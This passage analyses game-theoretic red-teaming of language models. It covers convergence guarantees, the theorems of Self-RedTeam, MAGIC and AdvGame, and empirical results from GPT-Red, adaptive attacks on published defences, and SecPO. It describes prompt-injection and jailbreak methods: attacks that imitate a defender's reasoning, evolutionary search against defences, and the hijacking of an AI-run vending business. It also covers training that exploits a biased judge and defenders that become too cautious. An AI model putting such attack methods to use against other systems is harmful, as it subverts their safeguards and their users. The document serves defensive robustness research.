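The double-oracle method provably reaches a Nash equilibrium if the strategy sets are finite or compact, the oracles and payoffs are exact, and the two sides' rewards sum to zero. The result is useful only if the developer can deploy the mixture the method returns. Language-model training satisfies the condition on strategy sets but only approximates the others.

The training game is finite, but the guarantee covers only the strategies its rules allow. Active Attacks limits its attackers to 20 tokens, the Gamified Red Teaming Solver limits each turn to 50, and Self-RedTeam's game lasts a single exchange. Even with perfect oracles, an equilibrium of one of these games would not bound how often a longer attack succeeds.

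### When the attacker's oracle falls short

Suppose the attacker's oracle returns an attack that succeeds at a rate $m_A$ against the defender's mixture, and the defender's oracle returns a defender that lets the attacker's mixture succeed at a rate $m_D$. The developer measures exploitability as $m_A-m_D$. If the defender's oracle is exact but the attacker's falls short of the best response by up to $\delta$, then

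$$m_A-m_D\;\le\;\text{Expl}(\sigma_A,\sigma_D)\;\le\;m_A-m_D+\delta.$$

An error in the defender's oracle adds to the upper limit in the same way. Nobody can observe $\delta$, because calculating it would require the best response that the oracle failed to find. A stronger attacker gives only a lower bound on $\delta$. For example, Active Attacks showed that the GFlowNet attacker was at least 31 points short of a best response to the Qwen defender trained on GFlowNet prompts.

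In the four-by-four example, suppose the attacker's oracle can never produce a3. In round 4 the defender plays only d3, and every attack the oracle can find succeeds 30% of the time. The defender can't improve either, so the method stops and measures exploitability as zero. The true exploitability is 30 percentage points, because a3 would succeed 60% of the time.

Oracle errors don't accumulate over the rounds. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that double oracle reaches an $\epsilon$-equilibrium if every response is within $\epsilon$ of the best one. This result depends only on the final round: if a response within $\epsilon$ of the best brings no improvement, the best response can improve the payoff by at most $\epsilon$. However, a developer who trains an attacker doesn't know what $\epsilon$ to use in the theorem.

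Bighashdel and colleagues give a weaker condition for PSRO with equilibrium weights to converge in a finite game, which is that the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. The loop must then continue after a failed search. If each training run has a 1% chance of finding the missing attack, the probability that 100 runs all fail is 37%, and it takes 299 runs to bring that probability below 5%. The developer doesn't know whether each run's chance of success is 1%, one in a million or zero.

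### Noisy payoffs and biased judges

If every measured success rate is within $\eta$ of the true one, an equilibrium of the measured game has a true exploitability of at most $2\eta$, because the best attack and the best defender can each be up to $\eta$ better than measured.

More attempts reduce the sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 2,600 attempts per entry are enough to bring all 10,000 entries of a 100-by-100 table within 5 points of their true values with 95% confidence. That makes 26 million attempts in total.

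Searching for the best response also turns random error into an upward bias. If an oracle tries each of 400 candidate attacks 100 times, and each has a true success rate of 30%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 44%, purely by luck. Testing the winner again on fresh attempts removes this bias.

Running more attempts doesn't reduce a judge's bias. In the simplest case, the judge has the same hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$ for every pairing, so the measured success rate is $f+(h-f)u$, where $u$ is the true rate. As long as $h$ is larger than $f$, this bias leaves the equilibrium unchanged and multiplies measured exploitability by $h-f$. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, measured exploitability would be 80% of the true value.

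Real judges make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, and training then favours strategies that benefit from those mistakes. In an example from Ma and colleagues, three chat models each wrote a news headline about Donald Trump on request, and the researchers' own toxicity judge scored the replies 15, 7 and 12. The solver would count all three as successful attacks, but Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, flagged none of them.

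Ma and colleagues also trained two versions of their judge, one on 30,000 examples and the other on 300,000 from the same dataset. The version trained on less data overfitted, and with it the contest between attackers and defenders became much less stable and mode collapse was more severe. Even an exact solution to the game with this judge would be a solution for the wrong payoffs.

### Rewards that don't sum to zero

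In a zero-sum game, a defender's equilibrium strategy also maximizes its worst-case reward. Neither Self-RedTeam nor AdvGame gives the attacker and defender exactly opposite rewards, and how this affects the guarantee depends on which reward terms are not opposite.

Suppose the attacker receives $u(a,d)+f(a)$, where $f$ might penalise bad formatting or unnatural text, and the defender receives $-u(a,d)+g(d)$. Neither side can influence the other's extra term, so subtracting $g(d)$ from the attacker's reward and $f(a)$ from the defender's doesn't change either side's incentives. The adjusted rewards sum to zero, so the usual zero-sum theory still applies. This covers the attacker's formatting and faithfulness rewards in Self-RedTeam. The defender's formatting reward fits this form less neatly, because the attacker's prompt can affect whether the defender keeps to the format.

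However, the equilibrium now protects against attackers who care about $f$, and real attackers may not. Suppose a natural-sounding attack succeeds 10% of the time against defender 1 and 50% against defender 2, while an unnatural attack succeeds 60% of the time against defender 1 and 10% against defender 2. If training deducts 60 points for unnatural text, the attacker always prefers the natural attack, so the defender always chooses defender 1. This is an equilibrium of the training game, but an outsider who ignores the penalty can use the unnatural attack and succeed 60% of the time. Without the penalty, the equilibrium would mix the two defenders and hold both attacks to 32%.

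In AdvGame, a penalty for drifting from the reference model restricts the game to natural language. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and leave other attacks to filters that detect improbable text.

AdvGame's main rewards depart further from zero-sum, since they depend on both players' choices and neither is the negative of the other. The stopping test still works here, because if neither player can improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. But different equilibria can give the defender different payoffs, and an equilibrium defender may do badly against an attacker with different aims.

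### A mixture the developer can deploy

In the four-by-four example, the best mixture is slightly safer than d4, the best single defender, but only while the attacker can't tell which defender is in use. If the attacker can tell, it uses the best attack against that defender and succeeds 68% of the time on average.

The mixture can also lose its advantage when the attacker makes repeated attempts. Against d4, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time. Against the mixture, the rate is 76% if the developer draws a new defender for each attempt, but 82% if one defender stays in place while the attacker tries a1, a2 and a3 in turn. A company that assigns one model to each user for a whole session would therefore do better to deploy d4.

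A single network that replaces the mixture has to sample its replies. If it always chooses the most likely token, its replies are no longer random and the guarantee for the mixture no longer applies.

### Self-RedTeam's theorem

The preceding conditions concern the search for an equilibrium, whereas several papers on language models prove what would hold if training reached one. Liu and colleagues state that, at a Nash equilibrium, Self-RedTeam's defender gives a safe response to every prompt. In their idealised game, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. They assume that a plain refusal earns 0.

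Let $V$ be the defender's expected reward at equilibrium. $V$ can't be negative, because the defender could switch to refusing everything and get 0. No prompt can give the defender less than $V$ on average either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The guarantee covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because the attacker would start sending any prompt that gave it an advantage. If training reaches only an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, each of the two steps can lose up to $\epsilon$, so $V$ is at least $-\epsilon$ and the expected reward on any prompt is at least $-2\epsilon$.

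A defender can have a non-negative expected reward and still give unsafe replies. If it gives an unsafe reply with probability $p$, and earns $-1$ for unsafe replies and the maximum of 1 for safe ones, its expected reward is $(1-p)-p$, which is non-negative for any $p$ up to one half. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37% of the time against the 14B Self-RedTeam model. A model with a 37% chance of replying unsafely to each prompt could still have a non-negative expected reward.

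The limit of one half can be reached. Suppose the best possible reply to prompt 1 is a refusal worth 0, while prompt 2 has a safe, helpful reply worth 1 and an unsafe one worth −1. The defender refuses prompt 1 and flips a coin to choose between the two replies to prompt 2. The attacker always sends prompt 1. Neither side can gain by switching, because both prompts give an expected reward of 0, but half the replies to prompt 2 are unsafe.

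Liu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by treating the defender's response to each prompt as a single reply with a single reward, whereas their trained model samples its replies. A stronger result holds for prompts that the attacker does send. A defender that can choose each reply separately would never give an unsafe reply to these prompts, since replacing it with a refusal would raise the defender's reward.

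The reward used in training also differs from the idealised one. A harmful answer to a harmless prompt loses $r_{\text{harm}}$ but gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$, because the defender was right not to refuse. If these amounts are equal, the total reward is 0, so a non-negative reward no longer implies a harmless reply. If $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{harm}}$, refusing a harmless prompt earns a negative reward, so refusing everything may no longer guarantee the defender a reward of 0.

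In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat their additional training terms as constraints on the players and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game. However, the proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, and one of the constraints forbids refusing harmless requests. Using a defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives safe answers to harmless ones as the fallback would repair the argument, but this assumes the defender can tell the two apart.

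The theorem may be more useful in reverse, as a way to put a lower bound on exploitability. If refusing is worth at least 0, the expected reward on any prompt is at least minus the exploitability. A prompt that draws unsafe replies 90% of the time has an expected reward of at most −0.8, so exploitability is at least 0.8. The developer can run this test with one such prompt and no best-response oracle.

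### MAGIC's theorem

*MAGIC* criticises the Self-RedTeam result for guaranteeing safety only on average, and offers a stronger guarantee based on subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the defender must reply optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The theorem also assumes that each prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal, where "safe" means having a reward of at least 0. It concludes that every reply the defender might give is safe.

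For a given prompt, an optimal defender uses only replies with the highest possible reward, since any other reply would lower its average. The safe fallback ensures that this reward is at least 0.

The conclusion is correct, but the theorem assumes most of it. The proof doesn't use the attacker, so it would work equally well for a defender trained without one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training against an attacker produces a defender that replies optimally to every prompt.

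A language model can't meet the condition exactly, since ordinary sampling gives every possible reply a nonzero probability. An approximate version is more realistic. If the defender's expected reward on each prompt is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, and unsafe replies earn at least $\Delta$ less than the best reply, then the probability of an unsafe reply to any prompt is at most $\epsilon/\Delta$. For example, if $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that probability is at most 1%.

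Training measures the average shortfall over the prompts that the attacker writes, though, and this average can be small even when the shortfall on rare prompts is large. If the average is 0.01, a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the training data could have a shortfall of 1, which is enough for every reply to it to be unsafe. The average sets no limit on the shortfall for kinds of prompts that never appear in training.

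MAGIC's alternating updates train the defender on the attacker's current prompts. Any safety on other prompts has to come from generalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### AdvGame and the hidden class of a request

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. They note that the penalty for drifting from the reference model gives the defender exactly one best distribution over replies to each prompt. They treat this solution as independent of the attacker, which leaves the attacker with one best response to it.

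They write the defender's solution as $\pi^*(\cdot\mid c,s,x)$, where $c$ is the true class of the request (harmful or harmless), $s$ is the original request and $x$ is the rewritten prompt. The trained defender sees only $x$. Its best distribution therefore has to average over the requests that might lie behind the prompt:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\mid x\big]\right),\qquad P(c,s\mid x)\;\propto\;\xi(c,s)\,\rho(x\mid c,s).$$

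Here $R_{\text{def}}$ is the defender's reward, $\xi$ is the distribution of requests in the training data, and $\rho(x\mid c,s)$ is the probability that the attacker turns request $s$ into prompt $x$.

The problem still separates by prompt, since a defender using a lookup table could choose the best reply to each prompt separately. But the solution now depends on the attacker, because $\rho$ determines how likely a given prompt is to be harmful. Suppose the right choice between answering and refusing earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, the reference model does each half the time, and $\beta=0.1$. The best defender answers a prompt 98% of the time if 40% of the requests behind it are harmful, but only 2% of the time if the attacker raises that share to 60%.

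The published argument for a unique equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to the defender that AdvGame trains. The equilibrium may still be unique, but proving it would need a different argument. The original argument does work if the prompt's wording always reveals the request behind it. AdvGame's faithfulness check helps meet this condition by rejecting prompts that change the meaning of the request. But the check doesn't help when people with different intentions would ask the same question, such as a nurse and a poisoner asking about a dangerous dose.

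A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily safe either. At the penalised optimum, the odds of an unsafe reply are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is now the reward gap between safe and unsafe replies. If the reference model gives an unsafe reply 70% of the time, the best defender still gives one 24% of the time when $\Delta = 2\beta$ and 0.01% of the time when $\Delta = 10\beta$.

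### Where cycles come from

A lookup-table defender that could see the class of each request would learn the right reply to each class once and never have to change it. An attacker could find new prompts but would gain nothing by returning to old ones. Cycles can occur only if fixing one weakness reopens another.

Limited capacity is one such reason. There may be no setting of the weights that resists a1 as well as d2 does and also resists a2 as well as d1 does. A larger network or a mixture of defenders could remove the conflict.

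Shared weights can produce the same behaviour even if some setting of them resists both attacks, because a defender that trains only on the latest attack may lose its resistance to the earlier one. Replaying earlier attacks during training can prevent this.

Ambiguous prompts are a third source of cycles. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, the attacker can write any request in a plain or an elaborate style, and the wording gives no other clue to whether a request is harmful. If the attacker uses the elaborate style for harmful requests and the plain style for harmless ones, the defender learns to refuse elaborate prompts. The attacker then swaps the styles and wins every round until the defender reverses its rule, and then the attacker swaps them back. A defender that trained only against the latest attacker would repeat this cycle even if it were a lookup table of unlimited size.

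At an equilibrium of this game, the attacker uses each style equally often for harmful and harmless requests, so the defender cannot tell them apart by style. The defender can avoid the trade-off only with more information, such as who is asking.

In such cases, the best reply also depends on how common harmful requests are. Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC* train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With the equal rewards considered earlier, refusing is better when more than a third of the requests behind a prompt are harmful. In training, the defender should then refuse a prompt that harmful and harmless users are equally likely to write. If only 1% of requests in real use are harmful, it should answer that prompt. A defender at equilibrium in training could therefore be much too cautious for its actual users.

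### The averaging rule in the Gamified Red Teaming Solver

Ma and colleagues' convergence proposition concerns the search itself. It assumes that each side updates its strategy by

$$\sigma_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\,\sigma_t+\alpha_t\,(b_t+\text{noise}),$$

where $b_t$ is an approximate best response to the opponent's current strategy and $\alpha_t$ is a step size that shrinks over time. (The paper's version has slightly different time indices.) This is generalised weakened fictitious play, a form of fictitious play that tolerates errors as long as they fade away. It converges in two-player zero-sum games.

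The solver they ran computes the weights from scratch each round, as ordinary PSRO does, instead of following this averaging rule, so the weights can change abruptly. In round 4 of the four-by-four example, recomputing the equilibrium moves all the defender's weight from d1 and d2 to d3, whereas the averaging rule with a step of one quarter would give d3 a weight of only 25%. The ordinary double-oracle theorem fits the solver better, but it requires oracles of known accuracy.

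The proposition also makes the optimistic assumption that the noise averages out and the best responses become exact in the long run. The solver gives each oracle call about the same amount of training, so there is no reason to expect the error to vanish. The error also won't average out if the attacker's training always misses the same kind of attack.

The condition on step sizes has a smaller gap. The proposition requires only that $\alpha_t$ shrink faster than $1/\log t$, which allows $\alpha_t=1/(t+1)^2$. These steps are so small that the initial strategy keeps half its weight forever, so the process can't reach an equilibrium that doesn't use that strategy. The standard theory rules this out by requiring the step sizes to sum to infinity.

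### A small pool may exist without anyone finding it

How large does the pool have to be? Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a player facing $c$ opposing strategies has a mixture of $k$ strategies, all equally weighted and possibly with repeats, that is within $\epsilon$ of optimal whenever

$$k>\frac{\ln c}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

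The formula applies to payoffs between 0 and 1. It follows from drawing $k$ defenders at random from the optimal mixture. The probability that a given attack's average success against this sample exceeds the value of the game by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. Among $c$ attacks, the expected number that exceed it by this much is therefore at most $c\,e^{-2k\epsilon^2}$. When this bound is below 1, at least one sample has no such attack.

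| Opposing strategies | Pool size for $\epsilon$ = 10 points | Pool size for $\epsilon$ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 attacks in the four-by-four example | 70 | 278 |
| $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens | about 11,500 | about 46,000 |
| $10^{10{,}000}$ prompts of 2,000 tokens | about 1.2 million | about 4.6 million |
| All defenders with 7 billion 16-bit weights | about 4 trillion | about 16 trillion |

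The first three rows give upper limits on the size of the defender's pool, and the last row gives one for the attacker's. The first limit is very loose, since three defenders are enough for an exact equilibrium in that example. A pool of 46,000 separately trained models would be far beyond any of the systems described here, though it is tiny compared with the number of prompts.

*Small Support Equilibria in Large Games* (2013) credits Althöfer with the logarithmic bound on support size for zero-sum games and reports that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta extended it to all two-player games. Approximate equilibria with small support therefore exist even when the players' rewards aren't opposites, as in AdvGame.

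These proofs don't give the developer a way to find the pool. The sampling argument requires drawing from the optimal mixture, which the developer doesn't have yet. The search can be exponentially long even when the equilibrium has only one strategy, as in Zhang and Sandholm's number-naming game.

In some games, even the smallest adequate pool is large. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that Lipton and Young's bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor when the error is a percentage of the game's value. It also derives a minimum number of oracle calls from this result, since a method that adds one strategy per call needs at least as many calls as the smallest adequate mixture has strategies.

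### What regret bounds add

The error bound for online double oracle depends on the size of the pool and comes from how the method updates its weights. In Dinh and colleagues' version, each player starts with one strategy and repeats the following steps.

1. Play the current mixture and observe how every strategy in the pool would have done against the opponent's mixture.
2. Shift weight towards the strategies that did well, using a rule called multiplicative weights.
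3. Find the best response, among all strategies, to the opponent's average play since the pool last changed.
4. If this response is new, add it to the pool and reset all the weights to be equal.

Regret is the difference between what a player lost and what the best single strategy would have lost against the same opponents. If both players follow these steps for $T$ rounds and finish with pools of $k_1$ and $k_2$ strategies, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most

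$$\sqrt{\frac{k_1\ln k_1}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{k_2\ln k_2}{2T}}.$$

With 50 strategies in each pool, about 39,000 rounds guarantee an exploitability of at most 10 points. Running an oracle in every round would take a lot of compute, so Dinh and colleagues also give a version that adds a response only when it would reduce the accumulated loss by more than a growing threshold. With the same pools and number of rounds, this version raises the guaranteed limit on exploitability from 10 to about 17 points.

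The bound is uninformative for short runs. Exploitability cannot exceed 1, but if every round adds a strategy to both pools, as in a typical PSRO run, the bound is above 1 from the second round onwards. It becomes informative only after many rounds in which the pools have stopped growing.

Dinh and colleagues write in their abstract that the final pool size depends linearly on the number of strategies in the equilibrium, but they acknowledge later that the pool can grow to include every strategy and that they have no better theoretical limit. Their evidence comes from games with random payoffs, where the pool stopped growing at a size that depended on the equilibrium. In the number-naming game, by contrast, both pools end up with every number if both players start with the lowest number and learn at the same rate.

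Unlike ordinary double oracle's guarantee, the regret bound holds against any sequence of opponents, including attackers who aren't trying to reach an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that few attacks succeed. If every available defender would have failed 40% of the time, a defender with no regret may fail that often too. To update the weights, the developer has to test each attack on every defender in the pool. This is easy for a fixed prompt, but an attacker that reacts to replies has to have a whole new conversation with each defender.

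The regret bound for multiplicative weights depends on the initial probability of the strategy that turns out to be best, as Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on virtual double oracle. On their payoff scale of −1 to 1, with a pool of 50 fixed strategies and equal starting weights, the bound falls to 0.05 after about 3,100 rounds. If the best strategy starts with half the weight, this takes about 560 rounds. Online double oracle resets the weights whenever the pool grows, so it loses any information the old weights held about which strategy is best.

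The convergence guarantee applies to the average of all the strategies played, not to the last one. To use it, a developer would have to keep the models from the whole run and draw one at random, with each model's probability equal to its average weight over the rounds. The latest checkpoint could be much easier to attack than this mixture.

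## Whether new attacks keep appearing

When the double-oracle method stops with exact oracles, no better attack exists. A training loop can also stop producing new attacks because the attacker is too weak to find the remaining ones, has collapsed onto one kind of attack, or is cycling through old strategies with the defender. The attack success rate can level off in all four cases.

### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

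Other measurements can separate these causes.

| Cause of the plateau | Most useful measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Cross-play between checkpoints | Some early attackers do better against a later defender than against an earlier one |
| Collapse onto one kind of attack | Fresh attackers that start from their original weights, or held-out kinds of attack | Different attacks succeed |
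| Weak attacker | A larger search budget, a stronger attacker model or human testers | Attack success rises |
| No better attack exists | All of these | Every attempt fails |

Tests in which new attackers fail can't prove that no better attack exists, because they cover only the attackers tried. If a new attacker succeeds, the old attacker may have collapsed, or the defender may have lost its resistance to earlier attacks. Comparing the new attacks with stored ones helps distinguish these explanations.

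Newly trained attackers can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to treat a prompt with an injection as if the injection weren't there, one that trains the model's outputs and one that trains its internal activations. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, ready-made attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the activation method. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model, on a different set of tasks. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output method and 37.0% against the activation method.

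### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published test of whether attackers keep improving. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each training episode has six steps.

1. The system picks a task and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal such as leaking private data.
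3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the defender's actions and the judges' feedback, and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider couldn't control.
5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to whether the attack worked and whether the defender finished its task.

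Revising one attack repeatedly, as in step 3, can work better than making the same number of independent attempts. It did in a test with an attacker that was prompted but not trained to attack, especially when the number of queries was large.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders reduced this problem, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. The attacker could then use its queries to probe its current defender for weaknesses. In the double-oracle method, by contrast, the attacker must choose an attack without information about which defender it will face. An attacker that can probe first can benefit from learning several attacks, even if one is best on average.

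An early run against nine frozen defenders supports this explanation. Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on one defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to particular defenders.

### Rises, dips and late discoveries

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to study how the two sides develop. The attacker tried to make the defender break its system or developer instructions. The attacker was an internal model without refusal training, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. Attack success rose when the attacker found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker then moved on to another approach.

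The cross-play results are evidence against a cycle, which would produce the same rises and dips. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender checkpoint, old or new. The defenders' robustness on held-out tests also rose almost steadily. It rose fastest and ended highest when the attacker kept learning during the run. Training against frozen attackers gave weaker results, even when they could query the defender and revise their attacks.

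Attackers trained without a learning defender did well mainly against the model they had trained on, and they were more likely to collapse. These results agree with those of Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who worked at a much smaller scale.

The kinds of attack changed as well. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote simple commands to disregard earlier instructions. Late in training, it began to imitate the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's plan as a conclusion it had already reached. These later attacks tended to be stronger and more complex. An outside research group independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

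These discoveries are the best evidence that a large loop can keep finding new kinds of attack. But the evidence comes from reading examples, since Wallace and colleagues don't plot the number of kinds over time. Cross-play results can't replace such a plot, because an attacker that kept refining a single tactic could also become stronger against every defender.

Another experiment shows how a weak attacker can create a plateau. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten held-out tasks of making a coding agent leak data. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next, and each made three separate runs. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. A developer who saw only GPT-5.5's results might have concluded that the agent's remaining defences were sound.

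GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having a costly new item ordered and then sold for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from weaker predecessors to train each earlier production model since GPT-5.2. The results vary widely with the test.

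| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in held-out scenarios from a public contest | Below 4% of attacks succeed |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a held-out field of work | It resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | It resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same contest | It resists all of them |

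The first result comes from testing GPT-5.6 in new scenarios against GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied the model's training attacks. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the test doesn't show how a new attacker would do after training against the finished GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

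The figure of 4% is also an average over attempts, so repeated attempts could break a larger share of the scenarios.

The held-out attacks in the second row were deliberately difficult. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each broad area, and all of agentic coding, from training. Between 11% and almost 50% of the attacks in these tests still succeeded. Some of these successes are due to ambiguous cases and labelling errors, which prevent any model from scoring 100% on certain tests.

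The perfect score in the last row comes from replaying attacks that people had written against earlier models. They had no chance to adapt these attacks to GPT-5.6.

Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection. They also caution that GPT-Red's win over human contestants doesn't mean it is better than people in general, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not.

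### When the attacker studies the defence

Testing defences against replayed attacks has misled researchers many times. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence's design. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

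Two of the defences try to keep an agent on its user's task, one by marking which text is trustworthy and the other by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Human contestants produced 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. A third defence uses an optimised safety prompt, and attacks trained by reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time.

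Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on compute. They argue that a defence that a group of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. In this game's terms, they were estimating the success rate of the best attack on a fixed defender. They checked every success by hand to rule out errors by the judge.

The study's results are weaker evidence about whether iterated training works, because none of the three defences that trained on adversarial examples involved a long contest in which both sides kept adapting. The study does establish that a low success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of a true plateau.

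For defences that rely on prompts, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. The attacker had to search for new wording but could keep using the same types of attack.

### What more attack compute buys

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the search budget. Most of their defenders were classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. Classifiers make attack success easy to judge, and using them allowed a comparison of models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

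The training loop kept a pool of attacked examples. In each round it added 200 new ones, optimised against the current defender, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Attack success rose smoothly with compute, both before and after adversarial training. If the attacks had run out, a larger budget would have made little difference. In one spam test, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. The attacker could recover its earlier success rate by searching for longer.

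Howe and colleagues then compared the costs to the two sides. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute needed for a 2% attack success rate. On a plot with logarithmic scales, their results lie close to straight lines, so that

$$A\propto D^s,$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model size they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender that spent four times as much on training would only double the attacker's cost. The attacker therefore gains the advantage if both sides keep doubling their budgets.

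Two other considerations favour the defender. The whole line shifted upwards for larger models, so each unit of training gave more protection, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. The defender also trains only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on each example. In the spam test, adversarial training used about as much compute as attacking ten examples.

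Adversarial training protected models only against attacks similar to those they had trained on. Training against suffixes found by gradient search also protected models against a weaker method of finding suffixes. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack was placed near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning. A developer who tested only suffixes would have seen steady progress and missed that attacks at the beginning still worked.

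It is uncertain how far these results apply to chat models and agents, because Howe and colleagues did little work on models that generate text. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute needed to break language models, also finds that size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness and that more attack compute improves attacks.

### Searching harder during training

Nasr and colleagues' attack became a test for later defences. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it against a model they had trained on much stronger attacks than earlier defences had used. For each of 19,157 training examples, a language model searched for a prompt injection that worked on the current defender. It proposed eight candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 240 per example and about 4.6 million in total. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

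SecPO also changes the reference model in DPO. Let $x_{\text{inj}}$ be an input with an injection and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the same input without it. The margin between the safe reply $y_w$ and the hijacked reply $y_l$ becomes

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}.$$

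Ordinary DPO uses $x_{\text{inj}}$ throughout, so it partly anchors the new model to the undefended model's behaviour under attack, whereas SecPO anchors it to that model's behaviour without an attack.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with the attacks already found against the Llama model, without searching for new ones. They then tested several versions of the Qwen model with attack methods not used in the training.

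| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Nasr and colleagues' search, 800 attempts | TAP, 800 attempts | Newly trained attacker, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence with simple fixed attacks and DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Searched attacks with DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Searched attacks with SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Better attacks and the new reference both helped. The last column comes from a fresh attacker trained separately against each version, which many studies lack. But this attacker was weak. It had only 4 billion weights, 100 training examples and ten attempts per test, and the two searches succeeded far more often against the final defender.

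On AgentDojo tasks, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO, again with 800 attempts per case. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had succeeded 2.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The 8.8% is seven of 80 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 17%.

For the attacks that still worked, the average number of queries also rose from 109 to 227, and the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages exclude failed searches.

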